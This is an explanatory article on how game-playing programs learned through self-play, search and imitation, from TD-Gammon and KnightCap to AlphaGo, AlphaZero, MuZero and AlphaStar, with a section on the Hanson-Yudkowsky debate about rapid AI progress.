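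TD(λ) does not prevent this. The values in this example come from real wins and losses, unlike the constant scores that worried Samuel, but all the games were against one bad opponent. Tesauro cited cases of self-play going wrong in checkers and Go, and people have since beaten self-taught Go programs that are otherwise stronger than any human.

One remedy is to add variety artificially. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, trained networks to judge Go positions and had them choose moves partly at random. A program can also start its training games from random positions.

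### Was it the learning method or the game?

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to backgammon itself and to self-play, and that temporal-difference learning was not essential. They tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with about the simplest method available. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, made a copy with small random changes, and played the two against each other. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards it. They repeated this 100,000 times.

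The researchers changed the original network only if it lost three games out of four to the copy, and later seven out of eight. This made a weak copy less likely to replace it through lucky dice rolls. The two networks also played each set of dice rolls twice, once from each side.

The resulting player won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player won 45%. Pollack and Blair thought this was about the level of Tesauro's early networks without hand-made features.

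They attributed it to how often the lead changes in backgammon. When their network played itself, each side's chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85% for as long as the players could still hit each other's pieces. Nearly every move could therefore affect the result, so the network could learn from it. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result and the loser learns nothing from the remaining moves.

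The researchers also compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents. Learning slowed once the network outgrew a weak opponent, and a strong opponent at first beat it too often for it to learn much. Self-play worked better than training against any of the three because it kept the network's chance of winning near 50%.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, which nobody had done before. The one with as many hidden units as the co-evolved network won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated the difference between the two networks at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

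Tesauro suspected that Pollack and Blair's method had only learned a weighted sum and made no real use of the network's hidden units. Pubeval uses weighted sums, so a network that had learned more than that should have beaten it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his network won at most 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights were still tiny when it stopped improving, and a network of this kind with tiny weights behaves almost exactly like a weighted sum.

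Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar levels, but not the rest of the argument. His repeat of the experiment supports the rest, because random changes and self-play produced a decent backgammon player from nothing. It seems that backgammon made it easy to get started and that temporal-difference learning supplied much of the later strength. To find out how much of the success depended on backgammon, researchers had to try the method on games without dice.

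### Checkers and chess

Chinook was a demanding test because its developers had spent five years tuning its weights by hand. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, a 1990 attempt to tune them automatically, with a method from Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, produced nothing as good. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) found in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* that weights learned by temporal differences could compete with the hand-tuned ones. Silver (2012) lists this in *Temporal difference search* among the cases where self-play led to master-level play.

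Chinook's training showed that self-play can work in a game without dice. But Chinook needed to learn less than TD-Gammon did, because people had already chosen its features, and its deep search and exact endgame databases could make up for many errors in the weights.

KnightCap, a chess program by Baxter and colleagues, gave a less encouraging result for self-play. It used a version of TD(λ) adapted to search. A chess program's score for a position comes from the position at the end of its principal line, so KnightCap adjusted its weights using the features of that later position. When the team used the positions on the board instead, KnightCap's rating rose by only 200 points in 300 games.

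KnightCap began with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else. Over three days it played 308 games against people and other programs on an internet chess server, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. The team had to stop it from learning to expect blunders. If its evaluation suddenly improved after an opponent's move it had not predicted, the program ignored the improvement, because the opponent had probably made a mistake.

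KnightCap's team also fixed the value of a pawn, as Samuel had fixed the weight on piece advantage, but only to make the other weights easier to read. When they let the pawn's value vary, it fell by less than 7% in 1,764 games. KnightCap didn't need a fixed weight to keep its scores connected to winning, because it learned from the results of its games.

Then the team started again from the same piece values and let KnightCap learn from 600 games against itself. In a 100-game match, this version scored only 11% against the one that had learned online, a gap of about 360 rating points. Baxter and colleagues explain that a chess program playing itself tends to repeat much the same game, while a stronger opponent forces it into positions it misjudges. Players on the server also preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap met stronger ones as it improved.

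The comparison is weaker evidence against self-play than it looks, because six hundred games is very few next to the 200,000 that TD-Gammon's early network needed. The starting weights also mattered a lot. When every weight began at the value of a pawn, KnightCap had a rating of about 1250 and gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 online games, so playing other opponents was not enough for fast learning either.

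A later chess program, Meep, did learn from self-play alone. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) reports that Meep started from small random weights and played at master level against people online. Like Samuel's program, Meep moved its direct scores towards the scores from its search, but it did so for every position in the search tree, whereas KnightCap learned from one position per search. Meep could therefore learn from lines that neither side played, including many bad ones.

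Programmers still vary the opponents in self-play. *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (2026) describes a program that learned 40 weights for a chess variant by TD(λ), with λ set to 0.7 as in KnightCap. It played 22,000 games, and in 30% of the batches it faced a frozen earlier version of itself instead of the current one. The only other source of variety in its training was random choice between nearly equal moves.

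## How do AlphaGo and its successors combine learning with search?

None of the methods described so far worked well for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, far more than in chess, so a program can't search every line very far. Hand-written evaluation functions also failed, partly because fights may stay unsettled for another fifty moves. Schraudolph and others tried to learn an evaluation function by temporal differences, but such programs only reached the level of weak amateurs on small boards.

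Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, avoided this problem by not using an evaluation function. It played positions out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counted the wins, much like a rollout in backgammon. Programs using it reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, kept the search but added neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

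### How AlphaGo learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a training process that began with imitation. A 13-layer network learned to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. On games it had not seen, it predicted 57% of moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier programs. The team also trained a cruder policy that predicted only 24% of moves correctly but chose its moves about 1,500 times faster.

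A network that predicts experts perfectly will also copy their mistakes. In the second stage, the team therefore made a copy of the imitation network and trained it to win. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The weights ρ changed after each batch of games according to

Δρ ∝ z · ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ,

where p(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to move *a* in position *s*, and z is the result for the player who made the move. Every move by the winner becomes more likely and every move by the loser less likely. This is a crude rule for any single game, since it also rewards the winner's blunders. But good moves appear more often in won games, and over 1.28 million games the difference adds up. The new policy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against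 Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

In the third stage, a value network learned to predict who would win from a given position if the second-stage policy played both sides. When the team first trained it on complete human games, the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, just after a move chosen completely at random. This brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The value network was then nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the second-stage policy, but needed 15,000 times less computation.

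### How the search uses the networks

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree through thousands of simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge. The search can then add that position to the tree, and the imitation network gives each legal move from it a prior probability P. AlphaGo evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate of the result with the outcome of one game that the fast policy plays to the end. The search adds this evaluation to the record of every move along the path. Each move's record holds the number of visits N and the average evaluation Q, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

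On the way down, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√(ΣN) / (1 + N),

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. Take three moves with 100 visits between them and *c* set to 1:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
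| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search explores B next, although A has the better average. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its average stays at 0.50, A has the highest total again after five visits. A larger *c* makes the search try less-visited moves more often. AlphaGo set *c* to 5, which would have sent the next simulation to C.

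When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be riskier, because an average over a few visits may be a fluke.

A learned value function sometimes badly misjudges a position, and minimax often passes the largest error up the tree. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* suggests that such errors tend to cancel when the search averages evaluations instead. But averaging can hide a single strong reply. Suppose a move is worth 0.5 against nine replies and −1 against the tenth. Minimax gives it −1, but after one visit to each reply the average is 0.35. The average falls towards −1 only as the search sends more simulations to the tenth reply.

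AlphaGo's search took its prior move probabilities from the imitation network, even though the self-play policy was much stronger. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves while the self-play policy concentrates on one. The value network worked better when trained on games played by the self-play policy.

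The team also measured what each part contributed. On a scale where a 230-point advantage means winning about 79% of games, the imitation network alone rated 1,517. Adding search with only the value network raised this to 2,177, and adding search with only the fast playouts raised it to 2,416. With both, AlphaGo rated 2,890. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

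### The match against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles when he played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. By then, DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played using search. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

Move 37 of the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts rarely play so early because it lets the opponent take secure territory below. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the stone proved useful later and AlphaGo won. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. This prior came from a network trained to predict human moves, so the move is a clear example of search leading AlphaGo to a choice that imitation alone would have made very unlikely.

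In the fourth game, Lee was behind when he played move 78, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. DeepMind also put the prior for this move at 1 in 10,000, but this time AlphaGo had not prepared for it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake came on move 79. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate did not collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of moves that professionals found senseless and resigned after move 180.

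The search formula may explain why the same prior led to such different results. The bonus grows with the number of simulations that reach a position. Suppose a million simulations reach the current position and ten thousand reach a position a few moves later. With *c* at 5, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.5 at the current position and 0.05 at the later one. The search is therefore more likely to find a surprising move at the current position than a surprising reply a few moves later. This explains why AlphaGo failed to foresee move 78, but the prior can't account for why its evaluation stayed wrong for several more moves once the stone was on the board.

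AlphaGo also surprised people who judged games by the margin, because it gave away points in the endgame when it was winning. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. If one move wins 95% of the time by about 2 points and another wins 90% of the time by about 15, their expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.80, so AlphaGo should choose the first. When several moves win almost equally often, the reward gives AlphaGo no reason to prefer the one that gains more territory. In 2017, a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in the first game of their match.

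Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, took this as an illustration of a wider problem in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). He pointed out that people expected a strong player to build a visible lead because people who try to win usually do. AlphaGo's objective didn't include building a lead, and the best way to achieve that objective turned out not to require one. He argued that the boards against Lee may have looked balanced to experts while Lee's chances steadily fell. He also thought that someone who believed they had spotted a mistake by AlphaGo was probably wrong.

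He wrote this after the second game and had to qualify it after AlphaGo lost the fourth. He then described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs" and acknowledged that the games might have looked even because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search. His point about the objective holds either way, since it follows from the reward. His advice to distrust one's own criticism is less reliable, because AlphaGo's good and bad moves could both look strange, and researchers have since found ways to beat KataGo, a stronger open-source program, with play that looks foolish.

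### AlphaGo Zero, with search as the teacher

AlphaGo used search only after its networks were trained, except in the games used to train its later value network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which made search part of training. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used no human games. A single network produced both the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*, and the search relied on that network alone, with no playouts.

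The method works because the network plays better with search than without it. The fully trained network rated 3,055 without search, playing its most likely move, and 5,185 with search. Even early in training, the visit counts from a search are usually a better guide to good moves than the network's initial move probabilities. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained the network to predict the search's move choices. The improved network then guided a better search, which provided better moves to learn from. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, likened this to capability amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems.

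The network's weights θ change so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result *v* and the actual result *z*. If the network predicted 0.6 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

The second term compares the network's probabilities with **π**, the probabilities from the search. In the opening, these are each move's share of the visits. For the three moves in the table above, the search gives 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, while the network gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The term is therefore 0.66, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.54 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly, so training raises the probability of A and lowers the other two. The third term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games. The constant *c* in this term is different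 from the *c* in the search formula, and AlphaGo Zero set it to 0.0001.

Because *z* comes from the end of the game, the first term avoids the flaw in Samuel's method. Tesauro worried that self-play without dice would explore too little. To address this, AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves partly at random and added random noise to the priors at the start of each search. A new network had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games.

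AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same kind of network and search but had started from human games. Master had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals.

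These matches don't show how much the lack of human data mattered, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than the version that beat Lee. Two design changes each raised its rating by about 600 points. For a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained the same network design only to predict human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

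AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later dropped some in favour of its own. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do, but it was slow to understand ladders, long chases across the board that are among the first things people learn. The order in which people learn Go was therefore a poor guide to what the program would know at a given stage.

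### AlphaZero and the Stockfish match

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same. The few changes made the method more general. AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, which allowed for draws, and it didn't assume that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent, an assumption that holds in Go but not in chess. It also dropped the 400-game test and always trained on games played by the latest network.

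In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training. But it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games in that time, and one chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

In the 100-game match that followed, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi program Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and won 60–40 against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

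Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, complained that the match used a year-old version with far too little memory for its 64 threads. Each side had one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its methods for spending extra time on critical positions. Other critics said Stockfish should have had its opening book. The two programs also ran on such different hardware that it was unclear what a fair match would be.

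The paper already partly addressed the complaint about openings. DeepMind had also run 1,200 games from the 12 most common human openings, of which AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. But Stockfish kept the same settings in these games, so the results didn't address the other complaints.

DeepMind repeated the comparison for a 2018 paper in *Science*, giving Stockfish 32 times as much memory and each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its share of the points fell from 64% in the first match to about 57%, which roughly halved the rating gap. The critics were right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program.

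The 2017 paper also questioned the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. Later events suggest that learned evaluation mattered more than the type of search. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions but kept alpha-beta search. Stockfish has since won most major computer tournaments, beating competitors that include Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

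### MuZero and planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out which position follows each move. Outside board games, a program often has no exact rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2019) describe MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules.

MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as the board or the last few screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. To look three moves ahead, the search applies the second function three times, without running the real game.

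In training, the model is given the first position from a stretch of a recorded game and the actions that followed, and its predictions are compared with what happened. It is trained to predict the rewards, values and search probabilities but not the board or the screen, so it can leave out details such as a moving background that affects neither the score nor the best action.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. It still needed to play the real game, and in board games the environment supplied the legal moves for the current position. When searching beyond that position, MuZero could consider illegal moves, but the network soon learned to give them very low probabilities because they never occurred in its games.

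MuZero's plans are harder to read than Deep Blue's because they pass through hidden states that need not correspond to any position a person would recognise. Deep Blue's principal line was a sequence of chess positions that a grandmaster could check.

### Does the method work outside games?

John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, warned in *AlphaGo Is Not the Solution to AI* (2016) that people were concluding too much from the Lee match. Monte Carlo tree search was known to work unusually well in Go, and he thought it unclear whether AlphaGo's method would work even for other board games. He was more concerned about exploration. DeepMind's Atari agents did badly on about a quarter of their games, and he suspected this was because they explored only by making small random changes to what they already did. Such an agent will rarely find a reward that requires a long sequence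 of correct actions.

AlphaZero settled the first doubt. Chess was a hard test because earlier programs using Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta. AlphaZero did less to answer the second doubt because, as in backgammon, every game ends with a result and self-play supplies a well-matched opponent, and an agent looking for a new drug has neither advantage.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, questioned the claim that these programs started from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the programs' designers had built in a great deal, above all the tree search, which the programs did not learn. He expected more general systems to need more built-in structure, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes.

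Silver and colleagues had listed the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero started with: the exact rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. They claimed that it needed no human knowledge of how to play well, which is compatible with Marcus's argument. AlphaZero later did without the symmetries, and MuZero's search did without the rules, but both programs kept the search, so Marcus's main example still holds. But tree search is a very general structure, and the success of one method in three board games and dozens of video games gives little support to his view that progress requires much more structure.

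The method has since worked in some areas outside games. Segler and colleagues combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks to plan how to make a chemical from available ingredients, and in a blind test chemists rated its routes about as highly as published ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used a method based on AlphaZero to search for mathematical proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker determined exactly whether each attempt was correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won. Chemistry has no such checker, and *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthetic Planning Needs Both Data and Expert Knowledge* (Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) argues that planners trained only on examples of reactions still lag behind those that include rules written by chemists. As both Langford and Marcus would predict, the method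 works best where a computer can easily and reliably determine what an action leads to and whether it succeeded.

### What AlphaGo Zero implies about the pace of progress

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument about whether one AI system could suddenly become far more capable than everything else in the world, a jump the participants called "foom". The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated this in 2008, and their exchange appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could produce very fast gains, especially once a system could improve itself. Hanson thought design mattered less than accumulated knowledge and the many specialised parts that different companies would develop and trade.

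Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. It learned without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors and without buying specialised parts from other Go companies. Within about two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human. AlphaGo Zero had not redesigned itself, so he concluded that very fast gains might not even require self-improvement.

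Hanson replied that his claim had been about systems with abilities as broad as the whole economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was a valuable addition, but most real problems still required complicated combinations of many tools. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most broadly capable systems, and we could learn little about that from one simple Go program.

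Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different claims. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can do without human expertise in a field where it can practise quickly and easily, which counts against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. The program learned in three days because it could play 4.9 million games in that time, and no one can run millions of clinical trials or product launches in three days. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and answered that people had also needed centuries to learn Go, and that it would be dangerous to rely on the untested assumption that the real world is too hard for a fast learner.

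AlphaGo Zero provides even less evidence about self-improvement in the sense the debate began with. Its training loop made it better at Go but didn't change its learning algorithm, network design or hardware, which people had chosen. A system that improved its own learning algorithm might improve faster over time, but AlphaGo Zero's results don't show whether that would happen.

Large language models have since become much more general than any game-playing program, and they provide some evidence for both sides. Their designs are fairly simple and they improve greatly with more computing power, which fits Yudkowsky's position better than Hanson's. But they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little complexity such systems need. He has also conceded that scaling alone might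 take them to roughly human level or somewhat beyond, and that they could stay there for a while before anything like a foom.

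## How were agents trained for StarCraft II and Dota 2?

Players of StarCraft II and Dota 2 see only part of the map and must act in real time for ten minutes or more. In Go, a player can see the whole board and stop to think, and a game usually ends after about 150 moves.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build armies, scout and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. A player sees enemy units only when their own units are close enough. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, because an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. It made thousands of these choices before it learned whether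 it had won.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the other team's base. The program OpenAI Five played all five heroes on its team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. It typically had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from.

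AlphaGo's kind of search is hard to use in these games. It starts from a known position, but a StarCraft player doesn't know what the opponent has built out of sight, and looking even a minute ahead means simulating hundreds of small steps. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each used a policy with a memory of what it had seen to choose actions directly, without search.

Hidden information also changes what good play is. In Go, a player with a perfect move loses nothing by playing it every time, but a StarCraft player who always builds aircraft in secret will soon meet opponents who prepare for aircraft, so players benefit from being unpredictable. Players in such games usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, often partly random, where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing at random, with each move equally likely. In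 a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives a player the best average result that can be guaranteed whatever the opponent does.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how self-play can fail to make lasting progress. Suppose an agent mostly plays rock. The next version learns to beat it by playing paper, the second switches to scissors, and the third goes back to rock. Every version beats the one before, but the agent ends up where it started because it keeps forgetting how to beat opponents it no longer meets.

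One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its earlier versions. The table shows the average result of each move against a growing pool of past versions, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

| Past versions | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 2 paper | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 | Paper or scissors |
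| 1 rock, 3 paper | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.5 | Scissors |

The agent still changes its move, but less often as the pool grows. The mixture in the pool approaches a third of each move, which is the equilibrium.

StarCraft has many cycles like this, since each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play wasn't enough to produce strong agents. As the pool grows, the agent plays more of its games against old versions it almost always beats, and it learns little from those games.

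### How AlphaStar used human games

StarCraft also had the exploration problem that Langford had raised, because a new strategy may succeed only after thousands of well-chosen steps. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units may lose when it tries aircraft because it doesn't know how to use them, so training makes it try them less often.

AlphaStar began with imitation learning. Its network learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting policy played better than 84% of ranked players.

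The team then trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with the usual reward for the result and no discounting. An agent tends to drop any strategy it isn't yet good at, so starting from the imitation policy wasn't enough to preserve that policy's variety of strategies. Throughout training, the team therefore penalized the agents when their action probabilities moved away from the imitation policy's. If people use aircraft in a fifth of their games and an agent has almost stopped using them, the penalty pushes it to keep trying them.

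The main agents also got extra rewards for following human plans. The program picked a human game at random and recorded the first 20 buildings and units the player made, as well as everything the player used later. The closer the agent came to this plan, the more reward it earned. This reward can encourage an agent to copy an opening even when another would win more often, so the team used each type of extra reward only a quarter of the time. In matches against people, the agents had no plan and chose their own strategies.

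During training, the team also gave the value function, which predicts the result of a game, both players' observations. This didn't give AlphaStar an unfair advantage because it used the value function only to learn, not to play. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% when the value function received only one player's observations.

### The league

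League training extends fictitious self-play to a population of agents with different roles. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents at once. Each of the game's three races (sides with different units and buildings) had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time the program saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new opponent, and by the end there were almost 900 of these copies.

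The main agents were trained to beat all the other agents. They played about 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against the frozen copies, and 15% against past exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. This last group was included to counter forgetting.

A main exploiter played only against the main agents and their earlier copies, and it didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general. If it found an attack that the main agents couldn't stop, they would keep facing it until they learned to defend against it. After saving a copy of a main exploiter, the program reset the exploiter to the imitation policy so that it would look for a different weakness. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

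League exploiters trained against all the frozen copies to find strategies that would beat the whole league. The program sometimes reset these exploiters too.

AlphaStar chose frozen opponents according to how hard they were to beat, to avoid wasting games on easy ones. Each opponent's weight was (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the agent's chance of beating it and a larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. An opponent that always loses has a weight of zero. The table applies this rule to three opponents with k set to 2, along with a second rule, p(1 − p), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

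| Chance of beating the opponent | (1 − p)² | Share of games | p(1 − p) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The first rule trains an agent to fix its worst match-ups instead of raising its average win rate. Suppose an agent always beats 99 opponents and always loses to one. If it played all 100 equally often, it would win 99% of its games and play only 1% against the opponent that beats it. Under the first rule, it plays every game against that opponent.

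But an agent that loses nearly every game also learns little. When a main exploiter had less than a 20% chance of beating the current main agent, it practised against earlier versions of that agent under the second rule until it improved.

In the finished league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among the main agents alone. More trios are possible with an exploiter than without one, but that can't account for such a large difference. Later main agents also consistently beat earlier ones, so the main agents were mostly making real progress.

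### What each part contributed

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, with 16,000 games running at once. Repeating the full training without one component would have been very expensive, so the team tested the components in shorter runs on one map with one race. The ratings below come from games against a fixed set of test agents. On the same scale, the strongest of the game's built-in programs that the team tested rated 603, and a very easy one rated 418.

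| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, AlphaStar played worse than StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" bot. Training it first to imitate human players fixed that, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 Elo points unless the team also kept the agent close to human play. AlphaStar is therefore a poor example of a program that learned strategy from scratch.

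The exploiters added another 284 points. Some of the test agents were league exploiters from the full training run, so the test favoured agents that had practised against exploiters. Online players may be less inclined than exploiters to look for a single fatal weakness.

Another test compared ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play gave a rating of 1,519, almost as good as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against the harder past opponents. But the plain self-play agent won only 46% of its games against its toughest past version, while the agent trained on the mixture won 71%. Because a rating averages over many opponents, it can almost completely hide that an agent has forgotten how to beat some of them.

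### The ladder and the complaint about speed

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that an early AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Critics objected that it had won partly through abilities no person has. It could see everything visible to its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. Its limit on actions also allowed very fast bursts at critical moments, and it never misclicked. Fast, exact control of a large battle can win games even with a mediocre plan, so the critics thought the result was weak evidence of strategic skill.

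The early version also played only one race on one map, and Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype that had to move the in-game camera then lost a game to Komincz. The loss is weak evidence against DeepMind's case, because it was a single game against a prototype.

For the final version, DeepMind worked out new limits with Wünsch and the game's developer. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Processing time delayed its reactions by about a tenth of a second, and it decided in advance when to look at the game next, on average about 0.37 seconds later. It still made slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents on average, but its peaks were much lower. When playing Protoss, for example, it peaked at 587 a minute, compared with a high of 1,814 among the human players.

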